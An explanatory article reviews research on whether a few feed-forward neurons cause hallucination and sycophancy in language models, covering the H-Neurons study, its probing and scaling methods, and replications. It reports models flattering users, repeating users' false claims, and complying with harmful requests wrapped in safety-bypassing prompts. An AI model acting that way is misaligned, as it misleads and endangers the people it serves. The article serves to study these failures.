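# Do small sets of neurons cause broad behaviors such as hallucination and sycophancy in language models?

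## What does it mean to say that a few neurons cause a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by examining its weights, which are fixed by training, and its activations, the values those weights produce on a given input. Much of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since about 2022, studies have traced broad abilities and failings of these models to a very small share of their internal units. Researchers first reported "skill neurons", whose activations predict the label a model will give in a task, and "knowledge neurons" for recalling facts, and then "safety neurons". In December 2025, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported neurons associated with hallucination. Other work has made similar claims about sycophancy,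 the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that claims that a few neurons cause a behavior tend to have three parts. A small fraction of neurons can be used to detect the behavior accurately, intervening on those neurons changes the behavior, and the neurons are already present before developers tune the model to follow instructions. How strong such a claim is depends on what a neuron is and what "cause" means.

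### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers. For every token in the text, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

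A layer adds to each token's vector twice. The attention heads make one addition, moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a user writes "I believe 18−12 = 5" and then asks a question, attention has to carry that 5 to the place where the answer begins. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, makes the other addition, working on each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labor in which attention routes information and feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

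The neurons in these claims belong to the feed-forward layer. In the models that Gao and colleagues studied, the layer takes the token's vector x and computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Here W_gate and W_up are matrices of learned weights, σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of z is the activation of one neuron. Neuron j therefore has one row in each matrix. It compares x with both rows, passes the first result through σ, and multiplies the two. A third matrix, W_down, then maps the activations back to the residual stream:

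h = W_down z = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the columns of W_down. The columns stay the same from input to input, and only the activations change. So a neuron can do just one thing, which is to add its own fixed vector to the stream, in a larger or smaller amount and sometimes with the sign reversed.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out this decomposition for an older, simpler kind of feed-forward layer and examined which tokens each fixed vector makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" more likely. Graduate students could match about 37 percent of the top-ranked tokens of GPT-2's vectors to a recognizable concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors, but most of the tokens remained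 unexplained. The method measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. The vector that the neuron adds is also an input to every later layer, and its indirect effects through those layers may be quite different.

The residual stream has no neurons of its own. In the feed-forward layer, a single entry of z can carry a meaning because σ acts on each entry separately. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates in this way, as Barez and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream. A direction is a vector in activation space, usually a weighted mix of many coordinates, that researchers propose as the model's representation of a concept or behavior.

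The numbers involved are large. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons in each, which makes 348,160. Gao and colleagues put the share of hallucination neurons in this model at 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons, roughly one per layer. (The "less than 0.1%" in their abstract is a looser bound, which would allow 348.)

### Five methods and one toy example

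Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, illustrate sycophancy with a subtraction. The user says that 18−12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model answers 5. Suppose that a toy model does this, although it answers 6 when the user offers no opinion. Suppose also that one neuron, N, has an activation of 4 on the prompt with the wrong claim and 0.5 on the neutral prompt. Each unit of N's activation raises the score of "5" over "6" by one point, and the rest of the model favors "6" by two points on both prompts. The margin for "5" is then 4 − 2 = +2 with the claim and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 without it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

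A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. To build one for sycophancy, a researcher would record neuron N, or more realistically thousands of neurons, over many answers, label each answer as sycophantic or not, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from the activations. In the toy case, the rule "activation above 2" would be enough. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe only reads activations, so it doesn't change the model's answer.

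**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. Setting N to zero lowers the margin to −2, so the toy model answers 6. If N's mean over ordinary text is 1, mean ablation lowers the margin to −1, and the model still answers 6.

**Activation scaling** multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor α. Zero removes the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it. Gao and colleagues varied α from 0 to 3. At 3, the toy neuron's activation is 12, which it might never reach on real text, and the margin is +10.

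**Activation patching** replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. Copying N's activation of 0.5 from the neutral run into the run with the wrong claim restores the answer 6. Copying the activation of 4 into the neutral run makes the toy model answer 5 even without a user claim. This second patch tests whether N is enough to produce the error, whereas ablation tests whether the error needs N.

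**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction w to the activations h, usually in the residual stream. A common way to find w is to average the activations over answers that show the behavior and subtract the average over answers that do not. The intervention is h′ = h + αw, so here an α of 0, not 1, means no change. Suppose that setting α to −1 lowers the toy margin by three points.

| Run of the toy model | Activation of N | Margin for "5" | Answer |
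|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim, no intervention | 4 | +2 | 5 |
| Neutral prompt, no intervention | 0.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Wrong claim, zero ablation | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| Wrong claim, mean ablation | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Wrong claim, scaling with α = 3 | 12 | +10 | 5 |
| Wrong claim, patch from neutral prompt | 0.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Neutral prompt, patch from wrong claim | 4 | +2 | 5 |
| Wrong claim, steering with α = −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |

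Multiplying neuron j's activation zⱼ by α adds (α − 1)zⱼwⱼ to the residual stream, so scaling a neuron is equivalent to steering along its fixed vector wⱼ by an amount that depends on the input. Scaling therefore has no effect on tokens where the neuron's activation is zero, while ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

The toy example is simplified in that the rest of the model contributes −2 whatever happens to N. In a real transformer, later layers take the altered residual stream as input and change their own contributions, so subtraction alone is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

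### Detection, control and localization

Every test in the table supports the claim that N causes sycophancy, but it is still unclear what N does. It might promote agreement with the user, or it might only promote the digit 5, in which case it would not make the model agree with a user who claims that 18−12 is 7. "N causes sycophancy" combines several claims that need different evidence.

Detection is the claim that a set of neurons predicts a behavior. Neurons can predict a behavior without causing it. For example, models make more mistakes about obscure people, so a neuron that responds to obscure names would predict wrong answers even if it contributed nothing to them. In that case, turning the neuron off would not prevent the mistakes. For this reason, Barez and colleagues accept a probe as evidence that information is present in the activations, but not as evidence that the model uses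 it.

Control is the claim that changing the set of neurons changes the behavior. Cutting a radio's power cable always stops the music, so the cable has causal influence over the music, but this does not show where in the radio the music is made. The cable also does not detect what is playing, since it carries much the same current whether the station plays jazz or the news. Similarly, if all of a language model's fluent writing depended on a particular neuron, removing that neuron would stop the model from agreeing with mistaken users, because the model would stop producing sensible sentences of any kind.

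Localization is the claim that the unmodified model produces the behavior in this set of neurons. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any search for the components where a behavior is easiest to read or influence, and they warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Cavus and colleagues distinguish a strong sense, in which these specific neurons and no others encode the behavior. A headline about "the hallucination neurons" suggests something close to the strong sense, which neither a good probe nor a successful ablation can establish.

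The evidence a user of the research needs depends on their purpose. A monitor that flags doubtful answers for human review needs only detection, so a reliable one is still useful if its neurons turn out not to cause the behavior. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy needs control, preferably without damaging the model's other behavior. Only someone who wants to explain the behavior, or to argue that removing these neurons removes its source, has to show localization.

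### What "hallucination" and "sycophancy" cover

The claims that a few neurons cause hallucination or sycophancy are striking because these behaviors are broad, and each term covers several different failures. It would not be very surprising if a few neurons controlled something narrow, such as whether a model closes a bracket.

Gao and colleagues define hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible but are inaccurate or unsupported by the evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define them more narrowly, as plausible falsehoods that the model states with too much confidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who introduce the hallucination benchmark *HalluLens*, define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the text in its prompt (intrinsic hallucination). They object to using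 falsehood as the test, and treat whether an output is true of the world as a separate question, which they call factuality.

The disagreement changes which answers count as hallucinations. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 this was false, since Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. A researcher who defined hallucinations as plausible falsehoods would count the Tokyo answer but not the Paris one. Bang and colleagues'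 other two examples are hallucinations under either definition. In one, the model says the latest Summer Olympics were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, and in the other it describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

These failures could easily have different mechanisms. Inventing a bookstore involves a gap in the model's stored knowledge, while answering "Paris" involves a failure to use what the prompt says, which depends partly on attention. There is no obvious reason why the same 35 neurons should be responsible for both, so evidence that they are would be important.

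Sycophancy is, if anything, a looser term. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, in which the claim is true, and from sycophantic praise, in which the model flatters the user. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18−12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. They count an answer only if the model gives the correct one under a neutral prompt. Without this condition, the wrong "5" could be sycophancy or ignorance, and a neuron that tracked wrong answers in general would look like a sycophancy neuron.

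In practice, a model can also flatter a user while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing tests mostly measure whether a model agrees or abandons a correct answer, and it introduces a separate measure of excessive praise. By that measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9 percent of its replies on moral reasoning and 0.3 percent of its replies to chemistry questions, so even this one form of sycophancy depends heavily on the subject.

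Other definitions of sycophancy are broader. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It counts a response as sycophantic if the model affirms the user in a way that compromises independent judgment or proper correction, so politeness and warmth alone do not qualify. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models can have the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict, and that a remedy for one may not work for the other. If changing a few neurons lowers a single score, the result therefore shows an effect on only one failure, on one kind of prompt. A researcher would have to show that the effect extends to the other failures and kinds of prompt before calling these the neurons for sycophancy.

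## What did the study of hallucination neurons do and find?

Gao and colleagues identified hallucination neurons using only trivia questions. They then tested whether these neurons also predict errors on other subjects, and whether scaling them changes how a model responds to false premises, misleading documents, users who express doubt, and harmful requests. They used six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (learned weights).

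### Choosing the neurons

The questions came from TriviaQA, a standard collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the model. To exclude questions whose outcome depended on the randomness of sampling, they kept only those the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They did not count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. This gave them 1,000 questions of each kind.

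With this filter, no question can appear in both groups. The questions that a model always gets wrong are presumably harder and about more obscure subjects, so a classifier could do well on these data by recognizing hard questions, or rare names in the answers, without detecting anything specific to errors. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would have addressed this problem, but the filter removes the questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

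GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marked only the answer tokens in each response, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Factual errors tend to occur in names and key terms, so averaging over the whole sentence would dilute any signal.

The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributes at each token. The activation alone is a poor measure, because a neuron with a high activation adds little if its output vector is short. Gao and colleagues used a score called CETT. In the notation introduced above, where neuron j adds zⱼwⱼ to the stream and h is the whole output of its feed-forward layer, the score is

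CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖ = |zⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", in *ReLU² Wins* for a different purpose. They wanted to make models run faster by skipping weak neurons. To find out how many a model could skip, they added up the outputs of all the neurons below a threshold and divided the length of the sum by the length of the layer's output. In LLaMA-2 7B, an older model from Meta, skipping about 70 percent of neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered test performance by about 1 percent.

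Gao and colleagues apply the same ratio to one neuron at a time and interpret it as the fraction of the information at that token that comes from the neuron, so a score of 0.01 would mean 1 percent. But the scores are not really fractions, because they add up to more than 1 whenever neurons partly cancel each other, as the thousands of neurons in a layer inevitably do. For example, if a layer has just two active neurons, which add 3 and −2 along the same direction, the layer's output is 1 and the neurons have scores of 3 and 2. A neuron's score can also rise while its own output stays the same, because the rest of the layer cancels more.

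A more serious limitation is that CETT uses lengths, which have no sign. A neuron gets the same score for an activation of 4 as for −4 (if the layer's total output has the same length), although the two activations change the stream in opposite directions. So CETT measures how large a neuron's contribution is compared with its layer's output, but not whether the contribution makes a false answer more or less likely.

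For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. This turned each response into two lists of numbers, with one number per neuron. They labeled the answer-token lists from false responses as positive and everything else as negative, including the other tokens from the same false responses. The 2,000 responses therefore supplied 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples. The extra negatives are there to keep out neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout a poor response. (One formula in the paper has the labels for true and false answers the wrong way round, but the explanation next to it is clear.)

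They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight θⱼ, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into a probability that the answer is false. The fitting procedure minimizes

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + |θ₃| + …)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a higher score on one raises the estimated probability of a hallucination. The classifier as described can also use neurons with negative weights, which are not H-neurons, so the neurons used to detect hallucinations may not be exactly the ones that the researchers later scaled.

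The value of λ determines how many neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and picked the one that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This is a sensible way to avoid neurons that the model needs for everything. But because they chose the set partly by its effect on TriviaQA performance, it is not independent evidence that the H-neurons are specific to hallucination if a model still answers trivia questions well without them.

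The small size of the set is also partly a product of the method. An L1 penalty can return a short list even if information about errors is spread over thousands of neurons. The documentation for the researchers' code recommends an L2 penalty instead for anyone who only wants a detector. L2 leaves most weights small but not zero, and it typically improves accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. This gain is modest, so the short list holds most of the usable information, but evidently not all of it. With only 4,000 examples and hundreds of thousands of neurons, many different short lists could fit the data about equally well, a problem Cavus and colleagues investigated directly.

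### Predicting errors

Gao and colleagues tested detection on one sampled answer per question, which is closer to ordinary use than the filtered training data. They used new TriviaQA questions, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and questions about things that do not exist. The factual sets contained equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

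On TriviaQA, classifiers using the H-neurons of Gemma-3-27B identified false answers with 83.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 percent for randomly chosen neurons. For another family of models, Cavus and colleagues summarize the study's accuracy gaps as about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. The classifiers were trained only on trivia, so their success on the biomedical questions in BioASQ is good evidence that they had not just memorized features of one dataset.

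Random neurons were 15 points better than guessing and the H-neurons were 34 points better, so random neurons provided nearly half of the H-neurons' advantage. Information about whether an answer is false must therefore be widespread in the network, as one would expect if many neurons respond in some way to unfamiliar subjects. The results on NQ-Open and BioASQ do not rule out this explanation, since models also make more mistakes on the harder questions in those sets.

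Questions about invented things are a different kind of test because they have no true answer. A model that describes a nonexistent bookstore is plainly answering without knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons had an accuracy of 43.1 percent on these questions, worse than the 50.6 percent for random neurons. Gao and colleagues say that H-neurons generalize strongly. That is fair for ordinary factual questions, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception on what may be the clearest form of hallucination.

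### The over-compliance hypothesis

Detecting hallucinations from these neurons does not show what the neurons do. Gao and colleagues propose that they promote over-compliance rather than encoding factual errors as such. Over-compliance is a tendency to satisfy the user's request even when this compromises truth, safety or integrity. It would make a model that doesn't know an answer more likely to produce something that looks like one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Hallucination would then have the same source as accepting a false premise, giving way to a user who doubts the model's answer or helping with a dangerous request.

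This hypothesis is attractive because it would explain why hallucinated answers are so often fluent and responsive to the question, and because it makes predictions that could easily have turned out false. If it is right, amplifying neurons selected on trivia should make a model more compliant in situations unrelated to trivia, and suppressing them should make it less compliant. Suppression should also lower the hallucination rate, mainly by making the model say "I don't know" more often. It wouldn't necessarily produce more correct answers, because the model would still lack the knowledge it needs.

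The training data do not select for over-compliance directly, however. The model attempted an answer in all 2,000 responses, so the classifier contrasted false answers with true ones, but never answering with declining to answer. To link false answers to over-compliance, the hypothesis must also assume that H-neurons contribute little when the model has the relevant knowledge, because that knowledge produces the answer, and that they cause the model to answer anyway when it lacks that knowledge. This is plausible and could be tested. H-neurons should contribute less on questions where the model says it does not know than on questions of similar difficulty that it answers falsely.

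### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the prediction about compliance by scaling the H-neurons' activations, with α between 0 and 3. They defined a compliance rate for each of four tests:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | A question that assumes something untrue | Answering without correcting the assumption |
| Misleading context | A passage of fabricated information and a question about it | Giving the answer in the passage |
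| Pushback | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after its first answer | Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one |
| Harmful requests | One of 390 forbidden questions, inside a prompt written to bypass safety training | Giving harmful information |

GPT-4o judged the responses to false premises and harmful requests. For the other two tests, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key. The pushback test also used GPT-4o as a fallback.

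Compliance generally rose with α, with an average slope of 3.03 for the smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, as seems likely, raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. Most of that range is amplification, which a developer would have no reason to use. Lowering α from its normal value of 1 to 0 would reduce compliance by only about two or three points, if the relationship is linear.

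The effect of α on behavior was not always linear. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance under pushback first rose with α and then fell. The researchers show that multiplying one neuron's activation by α multiplies its CETT by roughly α, because a single neuron barely affects the length of the layer's output vector. This describes the strength of the intervention at one neuron, but it doesn't imply that behavior changes in proportion, since later layers respond to the change.

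The result is still interesting because the selection procedure used no harmful requests or arguments with users. Neurons that merely tracked trivia errors would have had no obvious reason to affect tests involving either. The experiment supports the claim that H-neurons control compliance, though the average effect is modest. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they cause hallucination, because none of the four rates measures how often the model invents facts when asked a question.

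The test of misleading context poses a particular problem for the argument. It comes from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to measure whether models stay faithful to the documents they receive. The test uses about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, each paired with a passage that a language model wrote to support a wrong option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage is a long explanation that wood is magnetic. The standard prompt tells the model being tested to answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model that answers "wood is magnetic" has therefore followed its instructions, and *FaithEval* scores the answer as correct.

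Gao and colleagues count the same answer as over-compliance. A higher compliance rate on this test is therefore a higher score on the original benchmark, and by Ming and colleagues' definition, the amplified model hallucinates less. Bang and colleagues also hold that a model should follow the passage here, even where it is factually wrong. The other view has some merit, since a model that repeats whatever a document says will spread its errors. But when a user asks what a passage says, an accurate report of it is a true answer. The result is better evidence that the neurons increase reliance on the prompt than that they increase hallucination.

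Damage could also explain part of the rise. If tripling the activations weakened the model's access to its own knowledge, the model would miss more false premises, defer more to fabricated passages and change more correct answers to incorrect ones, even if it had no neurons for compliance. If the damage extended to what the model had learned in safety training, it would also refuse fewer harmful requests. Damage is a less likely explanation for a fall in compliance below the normal level when α is 0, so the results for α between 0 and 1 are more informative. The average slopes imply a small effect in that range.

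Researchers usually separate these explanations by applying the same scaling to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers. Gao and colleagues use random neurons as a baseline for detection but describe no such control for the scaling experiment, so it is unclear how much of the change in compliance depends on the H-neurons in particular. Cavus and colleagues later added this control, though they measured answer accuracy rather than compliance, and found that suppressing the H-neurons slightly reduced accuracy.

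Gao and colleagues caution that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that the main difficulty is reducing hallucination while keeping the model helpful. This difficulty would be expected under the over-compliance hypothesis. If the neurons promote answering in general, suppressing them could make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly.

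### Do the neurons come from pre-training?

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which further training teaches to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Gao and colleagues argue that the H-neurons are already present in the base model, even though over-compliance sounds like a product of the second stage, in which models learn to satisfy users.

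The researchers first applied the classifiers they had trained on the tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. Base models continue text and do not naturally answer questions, so the researchers ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the model at the end of the line. Tuning shifts the general level of activations, which makes the old threshold between "true" and "false" unreliable, so they measured success by AUROC, which requires no threshold. The classifiers did better than guessing for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, with AUROC above 86 percent for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

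The researchers also measured how much tuning changed each neuron's weights. They compared the direction of each neuron's weights (its row in W_up and its column in W_down) before and after tuning, then ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1), so a typical neuron would rank 0.5. In Mistral-Small, the H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97, which puts them among the neurons that tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. That difference from 0.5 is statistically significant but not large, and many H-neurons in those models must have changed about as much as ordinary neurons.

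That the classifiers transfer is good evidence that the signal they detect exists before tuning. But doing better than guessing is a weak test, because random neurons in a tuned model also did much better than guessing. If the classifiers partly detect obscure subjects, we would expect the signal to appear in pre-training anyway, because that is when a model learns which names are common and which are rare.

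The evidence on weights also has gaps. A neuron's activation depends in part on its row in W_gate, which the comparison leaves out. A neuron can also take on a different role without its own weights changing, if tuning changes the earlier layers that supply its input or the later layers that use its output. More importantly, both analyses concern only detection and weights. Showing that over-compliance itself originates in pre-training would have required scaling the neurons in the base models and finding a similar change in behavior, which is difficult to measure in a model that has not yet learned to comply with requests.

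Gao and colleagues explain the early origin by the way models learn to predict the next token. Training rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model has to guess when it lacks the facts. They cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for the view that pre-training makes hallucination inevitable. That work does derive errors from pre-training, but by a different argument. It compares producing text with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and proves that, roughly,

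rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity

with correction terms that are small in the relevant cases. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, such as the birthdays of people who appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

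The proof doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time or on the transformer design. It also allows for models that never make an error, such as one that always replies "I don't know", although such a model would fit its training text very poorly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that hallucinations survive later training in large part because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which agrees with the idea that models guess in order to satisfy a task. But the theory concerns how often a model makes errors and doesn't involve neurons, so the bound for Gemma 3 4B would be the same whether its errors depended on 35 neurons or on all 348,160.

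## Do the hallucination neurons hold up under independent tests?

Since December 2025, several researchers have repeated parts of the H-neuron study or applied its method to other models. Three of these studies stay closest to the original claims. Cavus and colleagues checked whether the method selects the same neurons when the data change. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tests whether neurons selected on one kind of task predict errors on another. Hugo Nguyen repeated the detection and scaling experiments on Gemma 3 4B and published the results on a personal website in March and April 2026. Two further studies extend the method, one to medical questions and the other to invented citations in a model with 32 billion parameters.

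### Detecting errors again

Nguyen followed the original procedure most closely, starting with 3,500 trivia questions, according to the site's methods page, *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*. The model answered 3,115 of them consistently in all ten samples, and Nguyen trained the classifier on 2,000 balanced responses. *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* (2026) reports that the classifier selected 38 neurons and identified false answers to new questions with 76.5 percent accuracy. Gao and colleagues found about 35 neurons and 76.9 percent accuracy for the same model, so this part of the study replicates very well.

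Cavus and colleagues used the same model and MedGemma 4B, a version of it that Google trained further for medicine. They selected even fewer neurons, between two and ten per dataset. On Gemma 3 4B their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on all three.

Cavus and colleagues say that these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two aren't comparable. Their "gap" is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the accuracy of a detector trained on H-neurons minus the accuracy of one trained on random neurons. They also attribute the original gaps to a different model family, but the figures match those that Gao and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 4B. Cavus and colleagues did not train a detector on random neurons, so it is unclear how close to 0.811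 a detector using a few random neurons would have come.

They also made two changes to the method that affect later results. First, their scoring program counted explicit refusals as incorrect answers, so if the model replied "I don't know" to a question ten times, the question was labeled a hallucination. Refusals have distinctive wording and should be easy to detect, so including them may have inflated some of the scores. Second, they kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including neurons that contribute more when the answer is true, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights.

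*NeuroActiSep* (2026) adds support for using neurons to detect hallucinations. It used very small sets of feed-forward neurons in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict factual errors on unfamiliar kinds of questions. It left for later work whether those neurons cause the errors.

### Why the list of neurons changes

An L1 penalty can choose arbitrarily between neurons that respond alike. Suppose that neurons A and B have almost identical scores, and that on one set of answers B's scores are all 1 percent higher. Suppose also that the classifier predicts best when the weighted total is twice A's score, which requires θ_A + 1.01θ_B = 2. Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and they all give exactly the same predictions:

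| Where the weight goes | θ_A | θ_B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Shared | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| All on B | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.92 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on neuron B, so the classifier drops neuron A. If it had been trained on another sample of answers in which A's scores were 1 percent higher, it would have kept A and dropped B. The L2 penalty is lowest when the two neurons share the weight, regardless of which has slightly higher scores.

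Which neuron the classifier keeps doesn't matter for detection, but it could matter a great deal for localization. Neurons A and B have similar scores, but each adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and perhaps only A's vector makes a false answer more likely. If so, a researcher who selected B and scaled it would find no effect.

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics to measure how much this problem affects a list of neurons. They acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb.

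| Diagnostic | What the researcher checks | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether each selected neuron has a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron | More than about 30 percent do | 19 of 22 do |
| Bootstrap stability | Whether refitting on resampled data selects the same neurons | Average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 | 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ, 0.45 on NQ-Open |
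| L1 against L2 | How many selected neurons also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | Fewer than half | 1 of 10, 2 of 8 and 0 of 4 |
| Random-neuron intervention | Whether scaling random neurons in the same layers has the same effect | Similar effects | About one point apart on TriviaQA |
| Overlap across datasets | Whether separate fits on different datasets select the same neurons | Jaccard similarity at or near zero | No neuron common to all three |

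Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten, 0.47 means they share six or seven neurons. That is moderate agreement, and the test was lenient because every resample came from the same pool of answers. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same average, 0.467, when they refitted their own classifiers with different random seeds.

The correlation result is harder to interpret because Cavus and colleagues do not say how many randomly chosen neurons correlate above 0.7 with another neuron. Such pairs may be common in a network with 348,160 neurons. The disagreement between L1 and L2 is more informative. Of the 22 neurons selected on the three datasets, only three ranked equally high under L2, which lets the classifier spread its weight across more neurons.

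The selection is not entirely arbitrary. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share about 0.0002 on average. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, appeared in both sets for Gemma and again in MedGemma's BioASQ set. MedGemma derives from Gemma, so these results are not fully independent, and nobody has yet tested the effect of scaling that neuron alone. But the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets share only one neuron, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets share none.

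The strength of the penalty matters as much as the sample. In *Neuron 4288*, an appendix on the site, Nguyen followed the neuron with the largest weight in the replication (12.17, or 1.65 times the next largest). The penalty is set by a number C, and a higher C means a weaker penalty. The neuron was absent at C = 0.3 and below, ranked first at C = 1, and fell to fifth at C = 3 and eleventh at C = 10. Nguyen's essay says that the neuron vanishes when the penalty is weakened, but by these figures it vanishes when the penalty is strengthened and loses rank when the penalty is weakened. On its own the neuron had an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron, and removing it from the classifier lowered accuracy by about one point.

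Loosening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 3 also increased the number of positive-weight neurons from 38 to 219 and raised accuracy to 80.5 percent. So the figure of "about 35 neurons" is specific to one setting of the method and one amount of data. The count also depends on the prompt. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to reason step by step before answering trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another.

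Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, obtained far longer lists of neurons. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using about 21,000 answers per model. An L1 classifier restricted to a single layer kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons. They also compared the neurons that best separated right from wrong answers with random neurons from the same layer. The selected neurons performed better in sets smaller than about 50, but the two kinds of set were equally good by about 300 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.863 for the best selected set.

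Some of these scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. A classifier can do well on the pooled data by recognizing which dataset a question came from. For Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, the error rates range from 5 to 74 percent. Based on the counts in their appendix, a detector that recognized only the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.77, close to their actual detector's 0.796. For Llama-3.1-8B, such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.67, well below the actual detector's 0.863, so the evidence that random neurons carry real information about errors comes mainly from that model. This result agrees with the original study, in which random neurons also did much better than guessing.

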